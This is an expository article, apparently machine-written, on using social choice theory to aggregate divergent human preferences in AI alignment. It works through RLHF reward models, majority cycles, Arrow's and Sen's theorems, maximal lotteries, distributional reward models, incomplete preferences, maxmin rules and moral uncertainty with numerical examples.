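# Social Choice Methods for Aggregating Divergent Preferences and Safety Requirements in AI Alignment

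## The problem and the basic tools of social choice

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's differing preferences into one collective decision. Its classic subjects are elections and welfare economics. In recent years researchers have also applied it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. They have done so because people disagree about how these systems should behave and what would make them safe enough to use. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to settle these disagreements, and in practice the training procedure does this by a rule the developer may never have chosen or even noticed.

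### How human comparisons train a model

A language model trained only to continue text from the internet produces repetitive or harmful output as well as useful output. Developers correct this largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) still describes as the standard approach. RLHF relies on people being able to recognise a good reply far more easily than they can define one.

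In the usual version, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), an annotator sees a prompt with two candidate replies and marks the better one. A large collection of such marks trains a *reward model*, a function r that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. The link between numbers and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

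P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a chance of about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a total penalty, to which each comparison adds log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). This term shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

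Further training then uses these scores in place of the annotators' judgements. The system's *policy*, its rule for responding, is a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Training shifts this distribution towards high-scoring replies but penalises departures from the starting model. At the optimum, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β at 10, a score advantage of 0.2 over another reply multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 7.4, so a small difference in scores can cause a large change in behaviour.

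The reward function r does not take the annotator's identity as an input. Suppose 65 of 100 annotators choose A over B. The model learns a reward gap of ln(65/35), about 0.62, whether every annotator is unsure and chooses A 65 per cent of the time, or 65 firmly prefer A and 35 firmly prefer B. The gap estimates a shared view in the first case, but in the second it decides between two conflicting views. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. That has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. When they differ over values, fitting the reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences.

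### Three replies to a risky question

Suppose a user asks a biology question that has an innocent use and a dangerous one. A developer puts three possible replies before 100 people: a full answer (F), general guidance without the hazardous detail (G), and a refusal with a referral to a qualified source (R). In the vocabulary of social choice the people are the *stakeholders*, or voters, and the replies are the *options*, or alternatives. The list of everyone's preferences over the options is the *preference profile*:

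| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | F | G | R |
| 35 | G | R | F |
| 25 | R | F | G |

Each ranking is reasonable on its own. The 40 want information to be available. The 35 prefer the middle option and fear the full answer most. The 25 would rather the system declined, but if it does answer, they want it to answer fully, because they think people given partial instructions may improvise the rest.

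A *pairwise win rate* is the share of the population that prefers one option to another. F beats G by 65 to 35, because the groups of 40 and 25 both rank F higher. G beats R by 75 to 25, and R beats F by 60 to 40. Majorities therefore prefer F to G, G to R, and R to F, which is a *majority cycle*. Whichever reply the developer picks, there is another reply that a majority prefers. The cycle comes from adding up the votes, even though no individual's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785. With these three rankings, a cycle appears whenever every group holds less than half the votes.

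No reward model can reproduce this pattern. Under Bradley–Terry, F must score 0.62 above G to match its 65 per cent against G, and G must score 1.10 above R to match its 75 per cent against R. F then scores 1.72 above R, which predicts that 85 per cent of people prefer F to R, but only 40 per cent do. Even giving the majority's favourite in each pair the higher score is impossible, because it would require r(F) > r(G) > r(R) > r(F), which is a contradiction. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. This holds for every scoring function, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula would not help.

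It is harder to say how often cycles occur. When Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three options at random, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. They also proved that, for a panel of three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. The proof assumes that people draw their rankings at random from a Luce model, which gives each reply a weight and fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining replies with probability proportional to their weights. In this model a random person ranks reply i above reply j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is the weight, so in a very large population the reply with the larger weight always wins and there are no cycles. The theorem's cycles arise when a fixed panel judges a growing list of roughly comparable replies.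 This resembles a feedback dataset, but it is weaker evidence about what a whole society thinks. A cycle can also exist below a clear winner, as in one example from the same work where three replies form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them.

### Arrow's theorem

With majority voting stuck, it is natural to look for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow came at the question from the other end in 1951, writing down properties that any acceptable rule should have and asking which rules have them. A property of this kind is an *axiom*, a precisely stated requirement that an aggregation rule must meet in every case. Arrow's rules take a preference profile and return a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

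- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity, also called weak Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
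- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies unanimity, non-dictatorship and independence, but it violates social ordering on the three replies because the majorities form a cycle. The conflict also depends on unrestricted domain, which requires the rule to accept the preference profile that produces the cycle. Overruling one of the three majorities could restore the ordering, but the example of the same 100 people shows why this has a serious drawback.

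Suppose the 75 people who put G above R form a bloc strong enough to get its way whenever its members agree. The collective ranking then has G above R. If it also has F above R, the 40 have prevailed over the other 60. If it does not, R is at least level with F, and since G is above R, G must be above F, which only the 35 want. Either way, part of the bloc has prevailed over everyone else on some pair. By independence, the rule must return the same result whenever the same people divide in the same way over that pair, whatever they think of the third option. Unanimity and the ban on cycles then extend this smaller bloc's power from one pair to every pair, so the argument can be repeated with the smaller bloc. Starting with the whole population, which has this power by unanimity, the repetition ends with a single person, who is a dictator.

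### Is alignment by vote impossible?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, with annotators as the voters and stretches of dialogue as the options. His example, with groups of 30, 45 and 25 per cent, is a majority cycle of the same form as the one above. He concluded that no unique voting rule can be used to train a model while treating all annotators equally. He drew a further conclusion from a theorem by Amartya Sen.

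Sen's theorem concerns private matters on which one person's preference should be decisive. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, retells the original story of two people, Prude and Lewd, and a scandalous book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each may decide whether he reads the book himself, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", and "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so respecting both rights and unanimity produces a cycle. Mishra recasts the story with three model outputs about a political party, but the two rights and unanimity are compatible under the rankings he gives, so the original illustrates the theorem better. He concludes that a democratically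 trained model cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and hence that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He advises developers to publish their voting rule along with the model, and to build systems for particular groups of users.

The advice to publish holds however one interprets the theorems, but the conclusion is too strong. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet five demanding conditions on every possible profile. It does not establish how good a rule can be if it partly relaxes one of those conditions. Sen's theorem assumes that everyone gets the same outcome, whereas a chatbot can give different people different answers. This solves only part of the problem, because many preferences about AI are what the Stanford chapter calls "nosy", meaning that they concern what other people receive. For example, people who want the risky biology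 question refused want it refused to others as well.

There are several ways to escape Arrow's theorem, and each has a price.

Arrow's rules use only rankings. Sen extended the framework to include utilities, numbers for how much each option is worth to each person. He found that utilities don't remove the impossibility unless the rule can also compare one person's numbers with another's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. With such comparisons, a rule can add utilities up or give priority to whoever is worst off. Somebody then has to decide how much frustration among the 40 outweighs how much alarm among the 25. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, and a person's click on the better of two replies doesn't show how their utilities compare with anyone else's.

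Grades are a less demanding form of extra information. If people grade the options, a rule that ranks options by their median grade satisfies the natural counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. Suppose everyone in the example grades their first choice "good", their second "acceptable" and their third "unacceptable". All three replies then have a median grade of "acceptable", and the resulting three-way tie is a valid ranking but doesn't help to choose between them. If the 25 instead grade both F and G "unacceptable", F's median falls to "unacceptable" while the medians of G and R stay the same. Grades can therefore break a deadlock that rankings cannot, provided that people mean the same thing by them. When people's thresholds for each grade differ widely, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

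Another way out is to stop requiring the rule to handle every profile. Suppose the replies are arranged on a line by how much they disclose, in the order R, G, F. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if they have a favourite point on such a line and like options less the further they are from it on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite wins. The 40 and the 35 fit this pattern, but the 25 do not, because they rank the middle option, G, last. Had they ranked the options R, G, F instead, G would have beaten F by 60 to 40 and R by 75 to 25. No other arrangement of the line makes the actual profile single-peaked, because whichever option goes in the middle, some group ranks it last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, leaves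 this fact about Condorcet's cycle to the reader as an exercise. Restricting the profiles in this way requires the designer to know something about people's preferences in advance, and it guarantees nothing if those preferences turn out to be different. Discussion beforehand sometimes brings preferences closer to a common line, but not reliably.

Society can also compromise by choosing a *lottery*, a probability distribution over options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) lets people and society rank all lotteries over the original options and does not require those rankings to be transitive. Under these conditions, exactly one rule satisfies Arrow's other axioms and treats all voters equally. Its top choices are called maximal lotteries, and at least one always exists, even when collective preferences over the original options form a cycle. One drawback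 is that two users who send the same risky question may get different replies by chance. Another is that the result assumes people compare lotteries only by which is more likely to give them the better option, ignoring how much better it is. If they instead maximize expected utility, as economists normally assume, the impossibility persists except where each person sorts options into just two classes. The assumption is least plausible when safety is at stake, because someone who opposes the full answer over a small chance of catastrophe is considering how bad the outcome would be.

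One can also weaken the axioms. Relaxing social ordering helps little if the options remain single replies. Allan Gibbard showed that if collective indifference may be intransitive while strict preference stays transitive, the only rules that satisfy the remaining axioms are oligarchies, in which a fixed group decides when it is unanimous and each member can block a strict preference against their own. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues reach the usual conclusion that when people supply only rankings, one must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoers. Reward-model training already weakens independence because, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out, under ideal conditions it orders replies by their Borda scores, or average win rates.

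Once independence is dropped, many more rules become possible, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters from which three established methods produce three different winners. One of them, ranked pairs, resolves a cycle by discarding its narrowest majority. In the biology question, that is the 60–40 majority for refusal over the full answer, so the method returns F, G, R. But if G is removed, R beats F. The ranking of a full answer against a refusal therefore depends on whether a third reply is on the list, and in RLHF the list is often just whatever replies the model happened to generate.

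### How the research programme formed

Six weeks after Mishra posted his paper, 27 researchers from social choice, philosophy and machine learning attended Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety, a workshop at Berkeley on 6–8 December 2023 organised by Vincent Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues drew on those discussions and turned the impossibility results into design questions about who gives feedback, in what form, and by what rule the developer combines it. For the last question, it sketched a procedure in which a panel ranks the candidate replies to each prompt and an openly stated rule merges the rankings before the reward model trains on the result. The three organisers later announced further meetings under the same name in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024 and in Paris in February 2026, and Holliday (2024), in *Call for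 submissions for SC4AI'25*, invited papers for one in Detroit in May 2025.

By June 2026 there was enough work for Halpern and colleagues to survey, and much of it consisted of theorems about particular training methods rather than proposals. They identify two differences between alignment and an election. First, voters judge every candidate, whereas annotators see a tiny sample of possible replies, so the reward model must extend their judgements to prompts, replies and people outside the data. Second, the behaviour of the trained policy is what finally matters, and the policy can violate an axiom that its reward model satisfies.

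## Representing disagreement and uncertainty about preferences

The three groups in the biology example know what they want, but real feedback seldom makes people's preferences that clear. Suppose 100 annotators compare a full answer with a refusal for a second biology question, and 50 choose each. As with the earlier 65–35 split, the fitted scores don't show why the annotators' choices differed. The split could have at least four causes, which call for different responses.

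### Four causes of an even split

Annotators may disagree because they make random errors, either because they are tired or because the replies are too technical for them to judge. The remedy in that case is to use more careful annotators. A single *utility function*, which assigns a score to each option, can then describe everyone's preferences, and a separate model accounts for the errors. The usual error model is Bradley–Terry, in which the probability of choosing one reply over another depends on the gap between their scores, here multiplied by a reliability factor. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, annotators with a larger factor follow the underlying scores more closely. Annotators with a factor of zero choose at random, however much better one reply is.

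The annotators may also be answering different questions. If half of them imagine that a pharmacist is asking and half imagine an anonymous teenager, their choices could differ even if all 100 agree on what each asker should get. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. They write utility as u(a, z), where a is the reply and z the hidden context, so the observed win rate is an average over z. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The answers depend on family income, which is not in the training data.

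A third explanation is that the annotators have no settled view. Each sees a case for both replies, cannot weigh one against the other, and picks one because the interface requires a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a *preferential gap*, meaning that the person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good, and cites empirical work showing that such gaps occur. Formally, the person has *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

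Finally, 50 people may firmly want the question answered and 50 may firmly want it refused, and none of them would change their mind with more time or all the facts. No single utility function fits such a group, so representing it requires a list of functions, one per person.

Confusing disagreement with error leads to bad decisions. A developer who treats firm disagreement as error may collect more labels and learn only that the split is very close to even. Or the developer may take a majority vote among three annotators per prompt, so that chance decides which side supplies the "correct" label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce their labels to the majority's choice. The opposite mistake is to treat errors as a point of view. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common faults in feedback data.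 If half a panel picks an answer with the wrong dosage because it reads well, their choice doesn't reflect an interest that needs protecting. The same book separates label noise from ambiguous preferences, but its definition of noise includes annotators who "make mistakes or disagree", which mixes the two.

When context is missing, a compromise such as general guidance may suit neither the pharmacist nor the teenager, although asking the user one question would have settled the matter. Counting an undecided person's click as a firm vote gives weight to an opinion that person doesn't hold. One anonymous click per comparison can't separate these causes of disagreement, but it helps to ask the same people again, supply the missing facts and accept "I can't say" as an answer.

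### From a profile to a distribution

For stable disagreement the natural object is a *profile of utility functions*, one for each stakeholder. Suppose the three groups in the original example rate the full answer (F), the general guidance (G) and the refusal (R) on a scale from 0 for their worst reply to 1 for their best:

| People | F | G | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
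| 25 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The table keeps the earlier rankings and adds the size of the gaps between options. The group of 35, for instance, would mind a refusal much less than a full answer. If a developer deletes the names and keeps only the shares, the profile becomes a *probability distribution over reward functions*, with 40 per cent on the top row, 35 per cent on the middle row and 25 per cent on the bottom row. Since feedback datasets are usually anonymous, this distribution is about the most that training could recover.

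Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the idea to language models with a method they call distributional preference learning. Their reward model returns a range of possible scores for each reply in place of a single number. In one version the scores follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that someone prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

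where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Training looks for the means and deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. With a gap of 1 between the means, the prediction is about 92 per cent if both standard deviations are 0.5 and about 64 per cent if both are 2. A second version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread stands for hidden context and not for a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited labels.

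The statistic r² measures how much the hidden context matters, with lower values meaning it matters more. It is the variance of the mean scores across replies, divided by that variance plus the average variance within each reply's distribution. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the normal-curve model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 on the two combined, even though the combined data did not record which instruction the annotators had followed.

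The researchers then tried the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The evenly-spaced-scores model did so for 32 per cent when replies were ranked by average score, but for 13 per cent when they were ranked by the 1st percentile of each score distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, against 68 for the ordinary model. These results are encouraging, but the test only compared scores and did not involve training a chatbot on them, and the researchers already knew what the hidden variable was. Their framework also counts careless mistakes and differences between annotators as hidden context, so a low r² in an unfamiliar dataset would not show which of the four causes was responsible.

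The method also learns a separate score distribution for each reply rather than a distribution over reward functions. It treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, which discards the information about which scores come from the same person. Suppose a generous annotator gives reply A 0.9 and reply B 0.8, while a strict one gives A 0.2 and B 0.1. Both prefer A, but if each reply's score is drawn independently at random from its two values, A scores higher only three times in four.

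Independent draws can still produce a majority cycle for some distributions. With three dice whose faces are 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Normal distributions cannot produce such a cycle, because the reply with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that learned reward distributions have several peaks more often where human raters disagree more, which suggests that the shape reflects real disagreement among people. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that different means and variances can predict exactly the same choices. For example, doubling every μ and σ in the formula above leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes fixing the scale with two anchors.

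### When the ranking has gaps

Representing an undecided person's preferences requires a different kind of mathematical object. Standard expected utility theory assumes *completeness*, which means that given any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, rebuilt the theory without this assumption. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that Aumann considered all the theory's axioms implausible as descriptions of real people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

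In the modern version, a set U of utility functions takes the place of one. It represents a person's preference if, for all options x and y,

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If some functions in the set favour x and others y, the pair is unranked. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave well-known conditions in 2004 under which preferences over lotteries have this form. When the lotteries range over a finite list of outcomes, two conditions are enough, as a more general theorem by McCarthy and colleagues implies. Independence requires that mixing x and y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they compare. A continuity condition requires that if every mixture of x and y that gives x some weight, however small, is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. When the space of options is infinite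 and complicated enough, these conditions can fail to guarantee that such a set of functions exists.

For a person torn between the outlooks of the 40 and the 35, U contains the top two rows of the table. Both rows put G above R, by 0.6 to 0 and by 1 to 0.8, so this person prefers guidance to refusal. The two rows order F and G differently, and likewise F and R, so those pairs stay unranked. Leaving a pair unranked differs from being indifferent between the options. If a clearer layout raised F by 0.05 in both rows, someone who had been indifferent between F and G would now choose F, but the torn person still could not rank them, because one row would still put F higher and the other G.

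Suppose 40 people have the utility function in the top row and 35 have the one in the middle row. The only preference they all share is G over R, the same result as before, because the condition "every u in U agrees" does not depend on whether the functions belong to one person or several. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers both readings. It describes an incomplete preference as the unanimous verdict of a family of complete ones, and notes that an economic decision maker may consist of several agents. A theorem about one person's indecision therefore also applies to groups. If people also disagree about facts, the set has to contain pairs of probabilities and utilities. Nau worked out the structure of such sets in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*.

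The shared mathematics leaves out two things that matter in practice. A set doesn't record how many people hold each preference, so a 74-to-1 split produces the same unanimous preferences as a 40-to-35 split. It also doesn't distinguish a torn individual, who may resolve the question by thinking longer without anyone else losing out, from a divided group, where any resolution leaves someone with less than they wanted.

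Unanimous agreement also disappears quickly as groups are added. Once the 25 are included, the groups no longer all rank even G above R. With the utilities in the table, the three groups do not agree on any comparison, including comparisons between lotteries. Weighting the rows by about 0.43, 0.26 and 0.31 gives all three replies the same average utility, 0.52. Every lottery over the replies therefore has that same average, so no group can gain from a switch between lotteries unless another loses.

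### Choosing by the worst case

A chatbot has to produce some reply even when unanimity ranks nothing. A cautious way to choose is *maxmin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989 for someone who cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The person has a single utility function u and a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. The value of an act f is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set:

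V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P

The person picks the act with the highest V. One distinctive axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either, so hedging between them never hurts. Another limits the usual independence condition to mixtures with acts whose outcome is certain, because mixing with an uncertain act can provide a hedge.

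*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) explains how the maxmin rule fits with unanimity. A policymaker who prefers f to g under every probability in the set can convince others that the choice is right. Maxmin meets a weaker standard, that others cannot convince the policymaker the choice is wrong, but it ranks every pair of options. The paper compares the two standards with criminal and civil law. A criminal court acquits by default unless there is proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court must find for one side. A developer who has the system refuse unless agreement on a full answer is unanimous follows the criminal pattern. In the biology example the groups agree on nothing, so the default alone would decide the outcome.

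To apply maxmin to disagreement over values, one can replace the set of probabilities with a set of utilities and choose the option whose lowest utility is highest. The 1989 theorem does not cover this use because it assumes one utility function. In the table, each reply is some group's worst, so F, G and R all have a minimum utility of 0. But a lottery that selects F with probability 0.4, G with 0.2 and R with 0.4 gives every group an expected utility of 0.52, and no lottery has a higher minimum.

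Group size does not affect the result, so a single dissenter would count for as much as the 40. The scale of the utilities matters, however. If the 25 doubled all their numbers, their preferences would be unchanged, yet they would look easier to satisfy and the probability of refusal would fall from 40 per cent to about 20. This kind of rescaling does not affect unanimity. Maxmin over people therefore requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which Arrow thought meaningless.

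Versions of the rule already exist in RLHF, usually for another purpose. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores for each reply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine them: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. But reward models can disagree when people do not. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found inconsistencies between reward models with identical configurations. Taking the minimum protects against a badly fitted model, but it protects a dissatisfied minority only if at least one of the models represents that minority's view.

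### Ethical theories as voters

A single person can also be divided between ethical theories. A designer might be 40 per cent confident that the outlook of the 40 is morally correct, 35 per cent confident in that of the 35, and 25 per cent in that of the 25. If the numbers in the table measure how strongly each theory favours each reply, the designer can multiply each number by their confidence in that theory and add up the results for each reply. Guidance scores highest at 0.59, followed by refusal at 0.53 and the full answer at about 0.48. Philosophers call this method *maximising expected choiceworthiness*.

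MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness wherever the values that moral theories assign to options can be measured and compared across theories, because they think moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts. In one of their cases, Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if the right decision depended on finding out which.

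Numerical scores for how good or bad a moral theory considers each action are often not meaningful. Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but plausibly does not specify how much worse. And when a rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty while utilitarianism requires it, there is no evident way to compare how much is at stake under each theory. For such cases, MacAskill (2016), in *Normative uncertainty as a voting problem*, proposed treating each theory as a voter, weighted by one's confidence in it.

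The book illustrates this with a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent, but knows that a crowd outside will riot and several people will die if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35 per cent confidence in a theory that ranks these options, from best to worst, as convict, retrial, acquit; 34 per cent in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict; and 31 per cent in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. If she followed the theory she has most confidence in, she would convict a man she believes is innocent, although the other two theories, which together have 65 per cent of her confidence, rank this last. For each theory, the Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, multiplied by her percentage confidence in that theory. The retrial wins with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction.

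Pairwise majority voting would choose the retrial too. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord nonetheless reject every method that always elects an option that beats all others in pairwise votes when there is one. They do so because a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin implies that, under any such method, becoming more confident in a theory can sometimes make the outcome worse by that theory's own standards. In their example, a military commander is choosing among four plans. New arguments raise her confidence in one theory from 1/16 to 5/20, and a standard majority-based method switches from the plan this theory ranks second to the one it ranks third. The equivalent in an election is a voter who would have got a better result by staying at home. They also set aside concerns about strategic voting, because moral theories, unlike human stakeholders, cannot misreport their rankings. A rule that works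 well for one person's moral doubts may therefore work less well for a population.

The Borda rule treats the steps between ranks as equal, which brings back a kind of measurement that Kant's theory was supposed to lack. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) adds that the rule's result depends on how one divides the possibilities into options, and he doubts that any natural measure can remove this problem. He prefers the uncovered set, which keeps every option that no other option defeats in a particularly strong sense. However, it keeps all three options in a three-way majority cycle. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

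### Are preferences the right target?

All of these methods take preferences, or rankings that resemble them, as input. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake. A preference records that one thing is better than another, but not why, and people construct their preferences as needed from values such as honesty or fairness. A record of past choices is therefore a poor guide to what they would endorse in a new situation.

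Reported preferences also do not always bear on the question at hand. If users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that does not settle whether such a model is acceptable, and one might reasonably give copyright holders a veto. Likewise, if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority judgements will miss it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They point out that RLHF already works partly this way, since annotators judge replies by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness and seldom report what they want for themselves.

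*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the criticism further. If interacting with an AI system shapes what people want, the system can satisfy their expressed preferences by changing them, and a measure of preference satisfaction cannot distinguish this from respecting their choices.

One reply is to use *informed* preferences, what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial answer. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but it gives no guidance when their values drift, or when they adapt to an oppressive environment and neither the old nor the new preference is better informed.

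A more far-reaching reply is that people also disagree about standards. Negotiators who cannot agree need some procedure for deciding, and they can use it to choose among rules of conduct instead of individual responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list social choice among the fields that a theory of negotiated standards would need. When agreement fails, they suggest asking what people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system if the effects on others are small. The risky biology question is hard because those effects may be large, and they concede that disagreement is more dangerous in such cases. Their objection is strong against treating an annotator's click as the final word on what is right, but much weaker against aggregation itself.

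Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that using collective preferences to avoid ethical disputes, as developers often try to do, only moves the disputes elsewhere, often out of sight. Somebody still has to decide who has a say, how to measure their views and which rule combines them. In one of their examples, a moderation system must decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child, documents the horrors of war and portrays a woman who is still alive. Polls of parents, historians and the platform's users might each produce a different answer, and choosing among these polls is itself an ethical decision.

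Halpern and colleagues would not dispute that aggregation rules contain ethical choices. They value social choice theory because it states those choices as axioms that people can compare and criticise, whereas ordinary reward-model training leaves them implicit in the loss function. This answers the complaint that the choice of rule is concealed, but it does less to address who has a say, because the axioms apply to a list of voters that somebody has already chosen.

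## What can be learned from people's comparisons

After deciding who has a say, a developer still has to find out what those people want. With enough anonymous choices between two replies, the developer can accurately estimate every pairwise win rate. But win rates don't measure how strongly people feel, and taking that into account can reverse the conclusion about which reply is better.

### The same win rate, opposite welfare

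Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B by 1 unit of utility, and 10 per cent prefer B by 20 units. If each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A about 73.1 per cent of the time, and someone in the smaller group almost never does. A's win rate is 0.9 × 73.1, or about 65.8 per cent, but its average utility advantage over B is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so people are on average better off with B.

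Now suppose that everyone prefers A by 0.654 units. The win rate is again 65.8 per cent, but the average advantage is +0.654. Anonymous comparisons of A and B will look the same in both populations, however many the developer collects.

The trouble arises because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. If the 10 per cent preferred B by only 5 units, A's average advantage would be +0.4 instead of −1.1, but its win rate would be 65.9 per cent instead of 65.8. That group would already choose A less than 1 per cent of the time, so a stronger preference for B could hardly lower A's win rate further. *The Sign Estimator* describes how the standard approach to training can therefore give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

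Halpern and colleagues explain that average welfare can be recovered from win rates only if choice probabilities vary linearly with utility gaps. If each unit of advantage added 2 percentage points to an even chance, A would win 47.8 per cent of the time in the first population, and the 2.2-point shortfall would correspond exactly to −1.1 units. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so a linear link can hold only while the gaps are limited. There is also no reason to expect people to choose this way. Social choice theorists call the worst-case loss of welfare from such missing information *distortion*.

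### What one comparison each can reveal

Under stronger assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the reply with the highest average utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each reply by a list of d numbers, φ, and each person by a list of d weights, θ. The person's utility for the reply is the weighted sum θ · φ. A person comparing two replies picks the first if θ · q is at least 0, where q is the first reply's φ minus the second's.

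θ can be pictured as an arrow, and the person says yes to every q on the arrow's side of the plane perpendicular to it. If the developer asks about random directions, the ones that get a yes are centred on the arrow, so averaging them recovers θ up to a known constant. If each question goes to a different person, the same calculation recovers the population's average θ, which gives the average utility of every reply. The number of people required grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

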